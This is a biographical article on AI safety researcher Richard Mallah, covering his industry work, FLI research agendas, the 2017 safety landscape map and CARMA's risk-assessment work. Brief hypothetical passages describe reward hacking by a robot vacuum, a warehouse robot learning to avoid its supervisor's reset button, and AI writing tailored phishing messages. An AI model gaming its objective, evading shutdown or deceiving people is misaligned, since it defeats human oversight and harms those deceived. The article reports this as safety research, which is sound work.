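# Richard Mallah's career: from AI industry work to the Future of Life Institute and CARMA

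## What did Richard Mallah study, and what did he do in the AI industry?

Richard Mallah is a computer scientist who works on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. He founded and leads the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research and policy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He also works part-time for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that began in 2014 and tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. He worked in commercial software before joining FLI and for some years while working there. CARMA credits him with more than twenty years of machine learning and AI work in industry.

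Mallah graduated from Columbia University in 2002 with a BS in computer science. The degree and year come from an interviewer's questions in *Richard Mallah of Cambridge Semantics Talks Analytics and Sustainable Communities*, published by icrunchdata, a jobs site for data specialists. Mallah answered without correcting either. His Future of Life Institute staff biography, *Richard Mallah*, adds a specialisation in intelligent systems. CARMA shortens this to "a degree in Intelligent Systems", while an older biography, Long Now Boston's *Richard Mallah*, has "computer science, AI, and machine learning". These look like descriptions of the same degree, and all three probably originated with Mallah. The Org's profile, *Richard Mallah*, also lists the BS and mentions later certificates in algorithmic trading and complex systems.

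He also studied Japanese at college. He told icrunchdata that comparing languages had later helped him in computational linguistics (the analysis of human language by computer), which became a large part of his industry work.

Little is documented about his first years after Columbia. The Future of Life Institute says he worked as a chief technology officer and chief scientist, without naming the companies, and credits him with more than a hundred technical projects in AI and machine learning. The only source for that total is his own biography.

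### BlackRock and tail risk

The earliest employer named in Mallah's biographies is BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. According to CARMA, he headed "enterprise risk management systems" there during the financial crisis, roughly 2007 to 2009. The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) biography *Richard MALLAH* (2025) says he headed the *development* of those systems. Both wordings better fit a job leading the development of software to measure risk than one deciding how much risk the firm could carry. Neither biography gives start or end dates, and the only other possible evidence for the job is Mallah's remark to icrunchdata that his earlier experience in financial services had been useful to his next employer.

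According to both accounts, Mallah came away from BlackRock with an appreciation of how "systemic tail risk" interacts with technology, foresight and efforts to reduce risk. Tail risk is the risk of a rare and extreme loss. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one place spreads through the links between institutions until the whole system fails.

A small calculation shows why people in finance put the two together. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10²⁰, which is effectively zero. If instead all ten hold the same asset, and each fails exactly when that asset collapses, the chance of losing all ten is 1%. Each bank's individual risk is the same in both cases, so software that checks banks one at a time cannot distinguish a safe system from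 one that will probably collapse within a century or so.

Neither biography describes an incident at BlackRock that illustrates the lesson. CARMA dates his serious interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people can, to 2010, after the crisis. He may therefore have connected the two in hindsight.

### Knowledge graphs at Cambridge Semantics

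Mallah's next known job is much better documented. icrunchdata reported that he had been Director of Advanced Analytics at Cambridge Semantics, a Boston software company, since June 2011. The company says a team from IBM's Advanced Technology Group started it in 2007. Altair, an engineering software company, later bought it.

The company's product, Anzo, applies knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with storing facts and concepts in a form that software can reason over. It stores data as a semantic knowledge graph, which contains things, the named relations between them, and descriptions of what these mean. The smallest unit is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Helio – has its head office in – Oslo".

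An ordinary business database stores data in tables. Its designers fix the columns in advance, in a plan called the schema, and every row has to fit them. That works very well for ten million card payments that all look alike, but badly when a company wants to combine payments with emails, contracts and staff records, because each new kind of fact needs a new column or table, and somebody has to rewrite the queries that join them. In a graph, a new kind of fact is just one more triple. Mallah drew much the same contrast to icrunchdata, saying that what people usually call big data has a huge number of rows in a few simple tables, while the data that companies care about are messier, with many overlapping schemas.

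He worked on the "unstructured" data side of the business, which dealt with text and similar material. Text analytics turns documents into data that a database can store. Microsoft's *Beyond Keywords* divides it into entity extraction, which finds the people, places, dates and so on in a text, and inference, which derives probable statements about the world from them. For example, an email at a bank might say, "On 3 May Priya told her brother Sam that Northgate will buy Helio." The software first marks the entities, which here are two people, two companies and a date. It then looks for relations, such as "her brother", which connects Sam to Priya. The sentence also contains two events, a tip and a takeover. An event usually has too many participants (who spoke, who listened, when, about what) to fit in a single triple, so it becomes a separate item with one triple for each participant. The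 bank's trading records, which were originally a table, can go into the same graph.

| Subject | Relation | Object | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | brother of | Priya | email |
| Tip-1 | speaker | Priya | email |
| Tip-1 | listener | Sam | email |
| Tip-1 | date | 3 May | email |
| Tip-1 | about | Deal-1 | email |
| Deal-1 | buyer | Northgate | email |
| Deal-1 | target | Helio | email |
| Trade-1 | trader | Sam | trading records |
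| Trade-1 | bought shares in | Helio | trading records |
| Trade-1 | date | 4 May | trading records |

A query is a pattern of triples with blanks in it. To look for insider trading, an analyst asks for anyone who heard about a deal and afterwards bought shares in the target:

```
?tip    listener          ?person
?tip    about             ?deal
?deal   target            ?company
?trade  trader            ?person
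?trade  bought shares in  ?company
(date of ?trade is later than date of ?tip)
```

The software searches for values that satisfy every line at once and finds Sam and Helio. Finding that answer requires both sources, because the email doesn't mention a trade and the trading records don't mention a tip.

Definitions can go into the graph too. If an analyst declares once that every brother is a relative, a search for trades by relatives of staff will find Sam, even though nobody labeled him a relative. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a standard way to write such definitions. Mallah spoke about it to a local semantic web group in February 2013. In his abstract on Meetup (2013), he described using the definitions to help language software interpret text and to let a company link the output of several language programs. He used "smart data" in the icrunchdata interview to mean roughly the same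 thing, with knowledge stored in the data, where other people can reuse it, rather than in the code of one application.

The weak point is matching people across sources, such as deciding whether the Sam in an email is the Sam in the trading records. Extraction produces guesses of varying certainty, and one wrong match can put a stranger's trade at the end of a suspicious chain, so a hit is only a lead for an investigator.

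The example simplifies a talk that Mallah was due to give in San Francisco on 1 April 2015. Cambridge Semantics (2015) announced that he would show how to trace fraud and insider trading through long chains of small clues, mined from chats, emails and call transcripts and compared with analyst reports, news and social media.

### What Anzo did, and what the company claimed for it

The research firm ISG (2012) reported that business analysts could use Anzo through a web interface without training in databases or programming, and that a version due in the second quarter of 2012 would handle unstructured information better. That was about a year after Mallah joined the company, which fits his statement that he led the text side but doesn't prove it. By 2016 the text product was called Anzo Unstructured. *Introduction to Anzo Unstructured* (Newell, 2016) describes pipelines that extract entities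 and relationships from documents, judge the sentiment of a text, and summarise or classify emails, websites and social media. Another product, the Anzo Smart Data Lake, was a large data store that let users run one query across different kinds of sources.

The performance claims come from Mallah, who was selling the product. He told icrunchdata that the text software had beaten competitors such as IBM's Watson and that it understood a hundred languages. He forecast that a future version would extract information from "millions of documents per minute". In *Transformational Text Analytics Flowing into Analytics for Enterprises*, Mallah (2016) wrote that the query engine could analyse "teraquads" at a time. A teraquad is a trillion quads, and a quad is a triple with a fourth field for the set of data it belongs to. He also wrote that the research firm Forrester had just named Anzo Unstructured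 the best enterprise text analytics platform. He gave no test data or hardware details for any of these figures, so they are best read as advertising, though they may be accurate.

In March 2015 the company gave his title as director of unstructured and big data analytics, and in December as Director of Advanced Analytics. That month he joined a panel on research priorities for robust and beneficial AI at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The other panellists included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of Baidu, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Cambridge Semantics' Richard Mallah at NIPS 2015*, his colleague Tekchandani (2015) called him the firm's "head of AI research" and said he led its research and development in machine learning and text analytics.

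Mallah left Cambridge Semantics sometime between mid-2016 and 2017. Newell still gave his title in the present tense on 12 July 2016. VentureFizz described him as formerly of the company in an undated article whose sales figures place it in 2017.

### Start-ups, and a worry about jobs

VentureFizz wrote about MarketMuse, which uses machine learning to advise marketers on what to write. Its software collects tens of thousands of articles on a subject, identifies which topics belong together, and compares a client's website with the result. Aki Balogh, who started the company, met Mallah at an event in 2013. Balogh said Mallah explained what the new technology could do and helped him think through how to apply it.

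Accounts differ on whether that makes Mallah a founder. Balogh told VentureFizz that he considers Mallah one of four founders, but the same article says Mallah was "in an advisory role" for the first two years. Gust's start-up profile, *MarketMuse*, lists a co-founder "Richard" from Cambridge Semantics. MarketMuse's own company history credits Balogh with the founding and calls Jeff Coyle, who arrived later, a co-founder. Mallah told icrunchdata only that he was on the board. Zonebourse's investor-data page, *Richard Mallah*, lists him as a founder and former chief scientific officer, which might explain why his FLI biography includes the title "chief scientist" without saying where he held it.

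His technical contribution is better documented, because there is a patent. *Systems and methods for semantic keyword analysis* (Mallah and Balogh, 2019) describes a tool that takes one or more keywords, gathers content with a web crawler and returns a list of related topics. MarketMuse says this technology underpins its platform.

Mallah was also an adviser or board member at OpportunitySpace, which matched undervalued government-owned property with possible new owners. His favourite example was ReSurfaced, a temporary beer garden and event space on an empty lot in Louisville, Kentucky. He said the company's platform had helped the organisers choose and secure the site, and a city bulletin, *ReSurfaced on Main Street*, lists OpportunitySpace among the contributors. His more recent advisory posts are closer to his safety work. Tech Policy Press' *Richard Mallah* lists him as senior adviser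 to the venture capital firm Lionheart Ventures and AI strategy director at SuccessIf, a careers organisation.

The icrunchdata interview is undated, but Mallah's comments about the beer garden place it in 2015, in June at the earliest. He said that ReSurfaced had run for a couple of months "last year" and had come back "in June this year" with a bourbon theme. It first opened in September 2014, according to Louisville Public Media's *ReSurfaced Brings the Party To Vacant Space in Downtown Louisville* (2014), published that week. Broken Sidewalk, a Louisville site on urban design, gave the run as 19 September to 25 October, which is closer to five weeks than two months.

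When asked which industry was ripe for disruption, Mallah chose custom software development, which he called his company's biggest competitor. He argued that most business programs have a great deal in common and differ mainly in the kinds of things they deal with. He proposed letting people describe how they see their part of the world and generating the applications and data pipelines from that description, without the "firehose of billed hours". In the same answer, he added, unprompted, that he was concerned about how more automation of this kind could affect employment and the economy, and that this was one of the issues he worked on as a volunteer at FLI. He did not say how many jobs he thought were at risk, or how soon.

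### Keystone Strategy

The last industry post in Mallah's biographies is at Keystone Strategy, a management consultancy, where he co-led the Fairness, Auditing, Transparency, and Externalities of AI Center of Excellence. SCAI places this before CARMA, but neither SCAI nor CARMA gives years. Keystone was active in the field by 15 April 2022, when one of its partners, Rohit Chatterjee, led a webinar on algorithmic bias, but this does not show when Mallah was involved. The evidence for his roles at Keystone and BlackRock comes from his own biographies.

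*The Legal Dangers of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, by Chatterjee and Choi, gives a clearer idea of what the firm meant by fairness and auditing. It traces unfair results to three sources. The data may reflect past prejudice. For example, a model that predicts reoffending learns from arrests, because nobody has a record of who commits crimes, and arrests reflect how the police have behaved. Training may add to the problem, since a model that maximises overall accuracy will fit the majority group best. A system in use can also learn from the effects of its own output, as when a recommender shows people a narrow range of items and then learns from what they click. The article recommends keeping records of the data, the model's settings and the system's purpose for auditors to follow, and continuing to check for bias after release. Mallah did not co-write the article. CARMA says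 his work at Keystone gave him a view of AI auditing and of "multibillion-dollar litigations", but names no case.

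## How did he join the Future of Life Institute, and what did he do there?

By his own account, Mallah thought about advanced AI for several years before doing any public work on it. According to CARMA's *Our Team*, he has taken AGI seriously since 2010 and has felt its risks to society to be urgent since 2012. The SCAI biography says he has "focused on advanced AI safety" since 2010, which is a stronger claim. CARMA's wording is safer because the earliest dated safety work with his name on it is from January 2015.

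FLI launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2014. In *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described a launch panel chaired by the actor Alan Alda and named the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn as one of five founding members. CARMA and SCAI both say Mallah joined in 2014, but neither gives the month or explains how he met the founders. FLI and his employer, Cambridge Semantics, were both in the Boston area.

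### Titles and pay

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that volunteers ran it at first and that a co-founder, Viktoriya Krakovna, coordinated them. Mallah still described his work there as voluntary when he spoke to icrunchdata in 2015. FLI's *Past volunteers* page lists János Kramár, who worked with Mallah on the institute's first research agenda, but not Mallah himself. This is weak evidence that he wasn't a volunteer, since the page is for people who have left.

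He was FLI's Director of AI Projects by 1 April 2016, the earliest known date for that title, when he presented slides in Italy. He was also Director of Advanced Analytics at Cambridge Semantics that year, according to the biography accompanying IEEE's *A Conversation with...Richard Mallah*, a video recorded in The Hague on 29 August 2016. He kept the FLI title until at least 2021, since the speaker biography in Oregon State University's *Considerations for More Scalable Trustworthy AI* uses it and mentions a post he held that year. By April 2025 he was Principal AI Safety Strategist.

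It is harder to tell when FLI began to pay him. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of the institute's tax returns, shows no spending on salaries from 2014 to 2020. In 2021 FLI spent $129,158 on salaries for non-executive staff, of which $124,136 went to Jared Brown, its director of US and international policy. That left about $5,000 for the others, so Mallah is very unlikely to have drawn a regular salary before 2022. FLI could still have paid him as a contractor, which the summary would not show. His profile on The Org has the heading "Principal AI Safety Strategist" but uses "Technical AI Consultant" in its text, and consultants are usually contractors. He has never appeared among the officers and key employees in the returns, but those lists cover only the board and a few senior staff.

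### The 2015 research agenda

Mallah's first documented contribution at FLI was to *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, a paper on what AI researchers ought to study. Russell, Dewey and FLI president Max Tegmark (2015) credited him and Kramár with "major input" to the initial version, but didn't say which passages came from whom.

Much of the paper concerns four ways an AI system can fail, each with its own kind of research. Verification means checking that the system meets its formal specification, and validity means that the specification describes the right system. Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means that people can still correct it once it is running.

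The difference between verification and validity matters because a system can be formally verified and still behave badly. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof doesn't help if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of collecting as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly dumps out its dirt and collects it again, which meets the requirement but never keeps the floor clean. A better requirement would be about how clean the floor is, but nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check it against.

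The paper also covers economics and law, including which jobs machines will take over and in what order. Mallah raised this worry with icrunchdata the same year, though nothing shows that he wrote this part.

FLI published a longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. In it, FLI thanked five of its people for lists of further research projects: Jim Babcock, Steve Greidinger, Kramár, Mallah and Tegmark. The survey breaks the broad topics into questions that a researcher could take on. One is whether anyone can predict 20 years ahead, or only six months ahead, that an industry will be largely automated. The survey also adds sections on forecasting and on ways to contain a dangerous system. FLI meant it partly for potential grant applicants.

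### The grants programme

That money came from Elon Musk, who committed $10 million in January 2015, and from Open Philanthropy. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Future of Life Institute announced that it would give about $7 million to 37 teams, out of nearly 300 applicants. The announcement lists six FLI contacts, but not Mallah. Open Philanthropy, which put in $1,186,000, said Daniel Dewey was "highly involved" in helping FLI run the call for proposals. Mallah may have helped in some way, but his biographies don't mention any part in choosing the winners.

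Mallah studied the funded projects. In *AI Safety and Beneficence* (Mallah, 2016), the slides he showed in Italy, he sorted 17 of them into seven lines of research. One line, which he called causal accounting, covers tracing why a system did what it did. It includes Manuela Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon on getting AI systems to explain their decisions. He added further topics, such as audit trails, under most of the headings.

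In the slides, Mallah also gives his earliest known account of how AI could become dangerous, dividing the causes into three kinds. "Enablers" are the abilities to model the world, decide and act. "Confusors" are reasons why people and machines misunderstand each other. "Accelerators" are things that make unpredictable outcomes arrive faster, such as systems that design better systems.

One of the confusors is "control leakage", in which facts about how people control a system get into the system's model of the world and from there into its plans. For example, a warehouse robot might earn points for every box it moves, and a supervisor might sometimes press a reset button that stops it for an hour. If the robot learns well enough, it will find that resets lower its score. It may then start avoiding the supervisor, although nobody programmed it to take the button into account. This is a version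 of a well-known worry in AI safety, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on.

### The 2017 Landscape

Nine months later, several of his headings, including causal accounting, reappeared in a much larger work, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (Mallah, 2017). In it, Mallah tried to provide a "comprehensive map and reference set for the field". Beneficence here means that an AI system does good, rather than merely avoiding harm. The main text is about 35 pages long, with more than 480 references.

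A note on the first page names only Mallah as the writer, although Long Now Boston calls him the "lead author". He thanked 15 people for feedback. Four were FLI directors: Krakovna, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Nate Soares and Andrew Critch were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of making advanced AI safe. Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, Jan Leike at DeepMind, Bart Selman at Cornell and Vincent Conitzer at Duke. The others were Stuart Armstrong, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Jessica Taylor and Roman Yampolskiy.

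Mallah said he had borrowed heavily from four earlier agendas. Two were MIRI's, one on the theory of rational agents and one on machine learning. The third was a review of practical safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and the fourth was FLI's 2015 paper. His opening sentence comes word for word from the 2015 paper. He also kept most of its main branches, but renamed "validity" to "validation" and added a branch for theory.

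| Branch | What it is about | Some of its topics | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Open problems in mathematics and philosophy | Decision theory, ethics, self-modification | 4 pages |
| Verification | Proving that a system meets its specification | Checked software, bug finding | 3 pages |
| Validation | Making sure the specification is the right one | Side effects, reward hacking, learning human values | 20 pages |
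| Security | Resisting attack and containing failures | Tripwires, containment, misuse | 3 pages |
| Control | Keeping people able to oversee and correct a system | Accepting shutdown, oversight, transparency | 5 pages |

Validation takes up more than half of the text, and some of its topics are nested six levels deep. Reward hacking, one of the largest validation topics, is when a system scores well without doing its job, as the vacuum cleaner does.

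### One branch, from top to leaf

For example, the map's Foundations branch includes "consistent decision making", which is about agents that make stable choices. One part of that is "safer self-modification". An advanced AI agent might rewrite itself or build a successor, which could do the same, so a small error at the start could grow with every generation.

The next level is "Vingean reflection", MIRI's term for reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that an author can't work out exactly what a character cleverer than the author would do. Similarly, an agent designing a smarter successor can't work out everything the successor will do, so it has to establish in some more general way that the successor will be safe.

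At the bottom is the "Löbian obstacle", a reason why the obvious general method fails. Suppose an agent may act only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is now to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The successor will find proofs that the agent could never find, so the agent can't check them one at a time. It needs a blanket guarantee that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Write S(a) for "action a is safe" and □S(a) for "T proves that a is safe". The agent then has to prove, in T:

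```
□S(a) → S(a)     for every action a
```

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any statement P, if a system like T proves □P → P, it also proves P. With S(a) in place of P, this means that if T proves the guarantee for every action, it also proves that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. A system that never proves anything false therefore can't prove the guarantee for every action. A builder could vouch for a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before.

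Mallah covered all this in two sentences, stating the obstacle and asking how agents could become very confident in others that reason as they do, without running into such paradoxes. Russell and colleagues had described much the same difficulty two years earlier, under verification. Mallah's two sentences and a reference are enough to tell readers that the problem exists and where to read about it, but not enough to explain it.

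The map adds links between branches. For example, Mallah linked self-modification to a section of the Control branch on how one algorithm can control another, because an agent that builds a successor has to control it. He linked logical uncertainty (being unsure what follows from things one already knows) to six other sections and gave a reason for each link. The Future of Life Institute turned the text into an interactive diagram, *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, where readers can click on a topic to read about it or hover over an orange line to see how two topics are related. The diagram looks much like the semantic knowledge graphs that Mallah had worked with for years.

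### Asilomar and afterwards

The subtitle is *Input for Brainstorming at Beneficial AI 2017*, referring to FLI's conference at Asilomar, California, which produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Mallah last edited the text on 2 January 2017, the day before attendees began to arrive. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, listed him as one of nine local organisers. On 7 January he sat on a panel about the technical research agenda with Amodei, Soares, Krakovna, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Stefano Ermon of Stanford.

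There is little evidence of how other researchers received the map. Long Now Boston calls it a "landmark", but in a speaker biography. Mallah's staff biography at the Future of Life Institute says his mapping work led to his appointment as head of a consortium in 2021, which would suggest that someone found it useful. The list of reviewers is better evidence than these biographies that specialists took the project seriously, since several reviewers worked on the problems he was describing, though they may not have agreed with how he arranged them.

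Mallah acknowledged that most of the techniques were still exploratory and that the field probably had important topics nobody had thought of yet. He recommended a portfolio of approaches, because research teams were working from very different assumptions about what AI would be like. That was reasonable in 2017, but it means the map is little help in deciding what to work on first. He also dropped the economics, law and policy that had been in the 2015 paper. The map came out a few months before the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and has no section on such models.

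The Future of Life Institute's later *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape* restored some of the missing material. It added ethics and governance to the technical topics, on the grounds that people must also decide what AI should aim at and under what rules. It works the same way as the earlier diagram. It has no named author or date, so Mallah's role in it is uncertain.

### Committees, workshops and a consortium

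While at FLI, Mallah took on several outside posts. The longest-running is at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards. He joined the founding team of its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in December 2015 and later sat on its executive committee. He also chaired its committee on autonomous weapons. Oregon State University lists him as chair of the AGI committee, but Long Now Boston lists him as co-chair.

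He has co-chaired two recurring workshops on technical safety, SafeAI and AISafety, which take place at AAAI and IJCAI, two of the main general conferences on AI. His FLI biography doesn't list the years or the other chairs.

The Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety was closest to his mapping work. Oregon State University lists him as the consortium's founding executive director in 2021. The directory entry *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (October 2021) describes a plan for an online knowledge base, built by consensus and updated continuously, that would cover the terminology, techniques, research gaps and people in each part of the field. This could have fixed a weakness of the 2017 map, which he made alone and which began to go out of date as soon as he stopped editing it. The entry lists the consortium as active, but Mallah's biographies mention his post there only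 for 2021.

He also served on the Partnership on AI's working groups on safety and on labour and the economy, and has advised The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, since at least 2016. The Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, made him an honorary senior fellow.

In the abstract of his Oregon State seminar, from 2021 or later, Mallah argued that safety methods that work for narrow AI will not automatically work for more general systems, because the gap between what a system can do and what it should do widens. He wanted researchers to adopt a security mindset, which means asking how a system could go wrong before trusting that it won't, and to judge each safety technique by whether it would still work on a more general system. He also expected modelling context to matter more, and AI safety and AI ethics to overlap more, as systems became more general.

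## How did CARMA begin, and what does Mallah do there?

Mallah set up CARMA with help from the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), FLI's sister organisation. FLF says its main focus is working out which new organisations could do most to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, and getting them founded and run well. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director and an FLF board member, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in an interview released in February 2025 that FLF provides seed funding, looks for leaders, helps design what a new organisation will do and supports its early operations.

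Aguirre said FLF had "sort of fully launched one thing", CARMA, which he called a technical AI policy shop that Mallah was leading. FLF then had two employees and had also taken over Wise Ancestors, originally an FLI-funded project on species extinction. CARMA calls Mallah its founder, which fits Aguirre's account, since an incubator can supply money and advice while someone else builds the organisation. Aguirre did not say whose idea CARMA was or how much money FLF put in.

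### Legal status and funding

CARMA is a project of Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), a California charity, rather than a charity in its own right. SEE is its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it houses the project legally and financially, and CARMA's jobs page describes the employer as "CARMA/SEE". This arrangement means a small group doesn't have to register a charity or run its own accounts. It also makes the group harder to study from outside, because a sponsored project normally doesn't file its own tax return, where readers could look up its budget or its director's pay.

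FLI has also funded CARMA directly. Its *2025 Grants* lists CARMA as a recipient of general support, which is money for the whole organisation rather than for one study. FLI's *Financial Statements* show that it gave $26.7 million to charities that year, but they don't break the total down by recipient. They also show that $45.2 million of FLI's $45.4 million income came from the Lightcone Foundation.

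Aguirre is on Lightcone's board too, and he advises CARMA. This gives him a position at CARMA, at the foundation that launched it, at the institute that funds it and at the institute's own main funder. FLI's accounts disclose the board seats, and such overlaps are common when one nonprofit helps to start another. But they make FLI's grant weak evidence of what an independent funder would think of CARMA's work.

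### When it started

CARMA's start date is uncertain. The Org lists Mallah as its executive director since November 2022. That would be well before Aguirre said in an interview that FLF itself was "just getting started". Filan recorded the interview at a workshop some time before releasing it, and Aguirre's remark that FLI had begun ten years earlier suggests he was speaking in 2024.

The Org's dates may be imprecise. It lists Mallah at FLI from April 2014, a month before FLI launched, and gives that start date for both of his FLI titles, although he still held the older one in 2021. He may have begun planning CARMA in late 2022, before it had FLF's support or any employees.

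Tech Policy Press calls CARMA "new" in an undated biography of Mallah. CARMA's staff and jobs pages have 2024 copyright notices, and two people on the staff page wrote a paper with Mallah that appeared in December 2024. CARMA therefore probably had a staff by the end of that year, though this evidence doesn't show when Mallah became its director.

An undated CARMA job advert, *AI Risk Management Researcher*, gives some idea of what Mallah wanted to build. CARMA was hiring two researchers at $150,000 to $180,000 a year, one to study whether the abilities of AI systems favour attackers or defenders, and the other to work on measuring the risks of AI systems more broadly. Mallah later co-wrote a paper on each subject.

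### Two jobs at once

Mallah stayed at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) when he started CARMA. CARMA says his work there includes research, advocacy and field building (helping more people and organisations work on AI safety). FLI still listed him as Principal AI Safety Strategist in February 2026.

CARMA now looks like the larger of Mallah's two jobs. When he was new to CARMA, Tech Policy Press introduced him as an FLI researcher and mentioned CARMA afterwards. His Singapore Conference on AI biography, dated 26 April 2025, reverses that order, introducing him first as CARMA's executive director and founder. The conference is his best-documented public engagement of that year, although the biography does not record whether he gave a talk or what he worked on there.

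### Programmes and people

CARMA's stated mission is to lower the risks to humanity and the biosphere from transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. Another CARMA version, also used in FLI's grant listing, says "society and the environment" instead and adds that CARMA works through research and "advocacy of that research". CARMA also says it wants "defense in depth", or several layers of protection, because it doesn't expect any single measure to be enough.

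The work falls into five programmes. Mallah directs all of them and, by CARMA's account, works across them.

| Programme | What it studies | Who has led it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Risk Assessment | How to find the risks of an AI system and estimate their size | Anna Katariina Wisakanto |
| Offence-Defence Dynamics | What makes a new AI ability more useful for harm or for protection | Kyle Kilian |
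| Public Security Policy | Coming threats to people's safety and rights, and how to prepare for them | Kilian, with Daniel Kroth leading parts of it |
| Geostrategic Dynamics | How AI changes relations between states and companies, and how to avoid conflict | Abra Ganz |
| Technical Safety | How to control powerful AI agents that are hard to align with human aims | No named leader |

Kilian spent over a decade in defence and intelligence work. Wisakanto trained in engineering physics, and Ganz in classics and logic. Technical Safety seems to have been CARMA's least developed programme in 2024, when the jobs page listed a detailed advert for a researcher on safer designs for general-purpose AI as "coming soon".

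These names come from the 2024 staff page, so some of the people may have left. The page lists twelve people, including Mallah and an executive assistant, but not all of them were full-time. Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer, was part-time. Giulio Corsi also had a research post at Cambridge, Corin Katzke worked for Convergence Analysis, and Akash Wasil was a master's student at Georgetown. A paper from April 2025 confirms that Wisakanto, Rogero, Avyay Casheekar and Mallah were at CARMA then.

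Besides Aguirre, the page lists two advisers. Eric Drexler, best known for his early books on nanotechnology, has also developed a model in which general intelligence comes from many AI systems that each perform a distinct task. Shezaad Dastoor manages the digital transformation of United Nations peacekeeping and belongs to OpenAI's network of outside testers.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

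*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, the December 2024 paper by Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, adapts the idea of an offence-defence balance from the study of war to AI and society. In its original form, the idea is that a state has more reason to strike first or build up its arms if the weapons of the period make attacking easier than defending.

For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software is useful both to attackers and to the company that wrote the software. The company can patch a flaw before anyone exploits it, but only if it finds the flaw early and its customers install the patch. The same ability could therefore do mostly good in one industry and mostly harm in another. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah set out to classify the factors that influence the outcome and work out what they mean for policy. They call the overall balance between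 attack and defense unclear and contentious.

At least one outside work, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), cites their paper among recent discussions of how AI affects the balance. It also gives a reason to doubt that there is one balance to measure, because people use the phrase for several different things, including how likely attacks are, how much damage they do and how difficult they are. A cheap hacking tool might make attacks more common but less harmful on average, so its effect on the balance would depend on which of these a reader cares about. The objection isn't aimed at CARMA, and it is a smaller problem for a list of factors than for a single score, but anyone using the list still has to say which outcome each factor is supposed to affect.

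### Putting numbers on AI risk

The most substantial CARMA paper Mallah co-wrote is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). It adapts a method of measuring risk that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear power stations.

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into a sequence of events and estimates how likely each one is. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generator fails to start one time in 100, and its batteries run out too early one time in ten. If these failures are independent, all three happen together about once in 10,000 years:

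```
0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year
```

The calculation also shows where to spend money. A generator that fails only one time in 1,000 would make this accident ten times rarer.

An AI system is a poor fit for this because nobody can take a neural network apart into components with known failure rates. Retraining can also change the system, and a capable one may fail in a way that nobody had diagrammed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

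They argue that the usual tests don't fill the gap. If testers fail to get a model to write working malware, the model may be unable to do it, or they may not have found the right prompt. Such tests show the least a system can do, but a risk assessor needs to know the most. Whoever writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can make the argument easier by defining the use too narrowly, and one false claim can invalidate the whole argument.

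### How the method works

An assessor using CARMA's method first defines the system and the setting, and then works through a catalogue of hazards. The catalogue divides everything relevant about an AI system into four categories:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about, such as biology or computer security.
- **Affordances** are what its surroundings let it do, such as sending email.
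- **Impact domains** are where harm could occur: to individuals, to society or to the biosphere.

Each category branches down through five levels to individual hazards. The hazards supplied at the bottom level are only illustrations, and the assessor has to add others that suit the system. Lists from older fields can suggest some of these. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of phishing, which appears in MITRE ATT&CK, a well-known catalogue of hacking techniques. Considering how AI would change phishing leads to a new hazard, in which an AI system writes deceptive messages tailored to each victim. This hazard belongs under domain knowledge, in psychology and cognitive science, because the system has to know how people think.

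The assessor then examines each part of the catalogue in several ways. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for this system and hold the others fixed. For phishing, they might ask what an assistant could do if it understood persuasion extremely well but was no better at hacking than it is now. If that assistant could talk a hospital's staff into giving up their passwords, it could do serious harm without better hacking skills, and a test of hacking skills alone would miss the danger.

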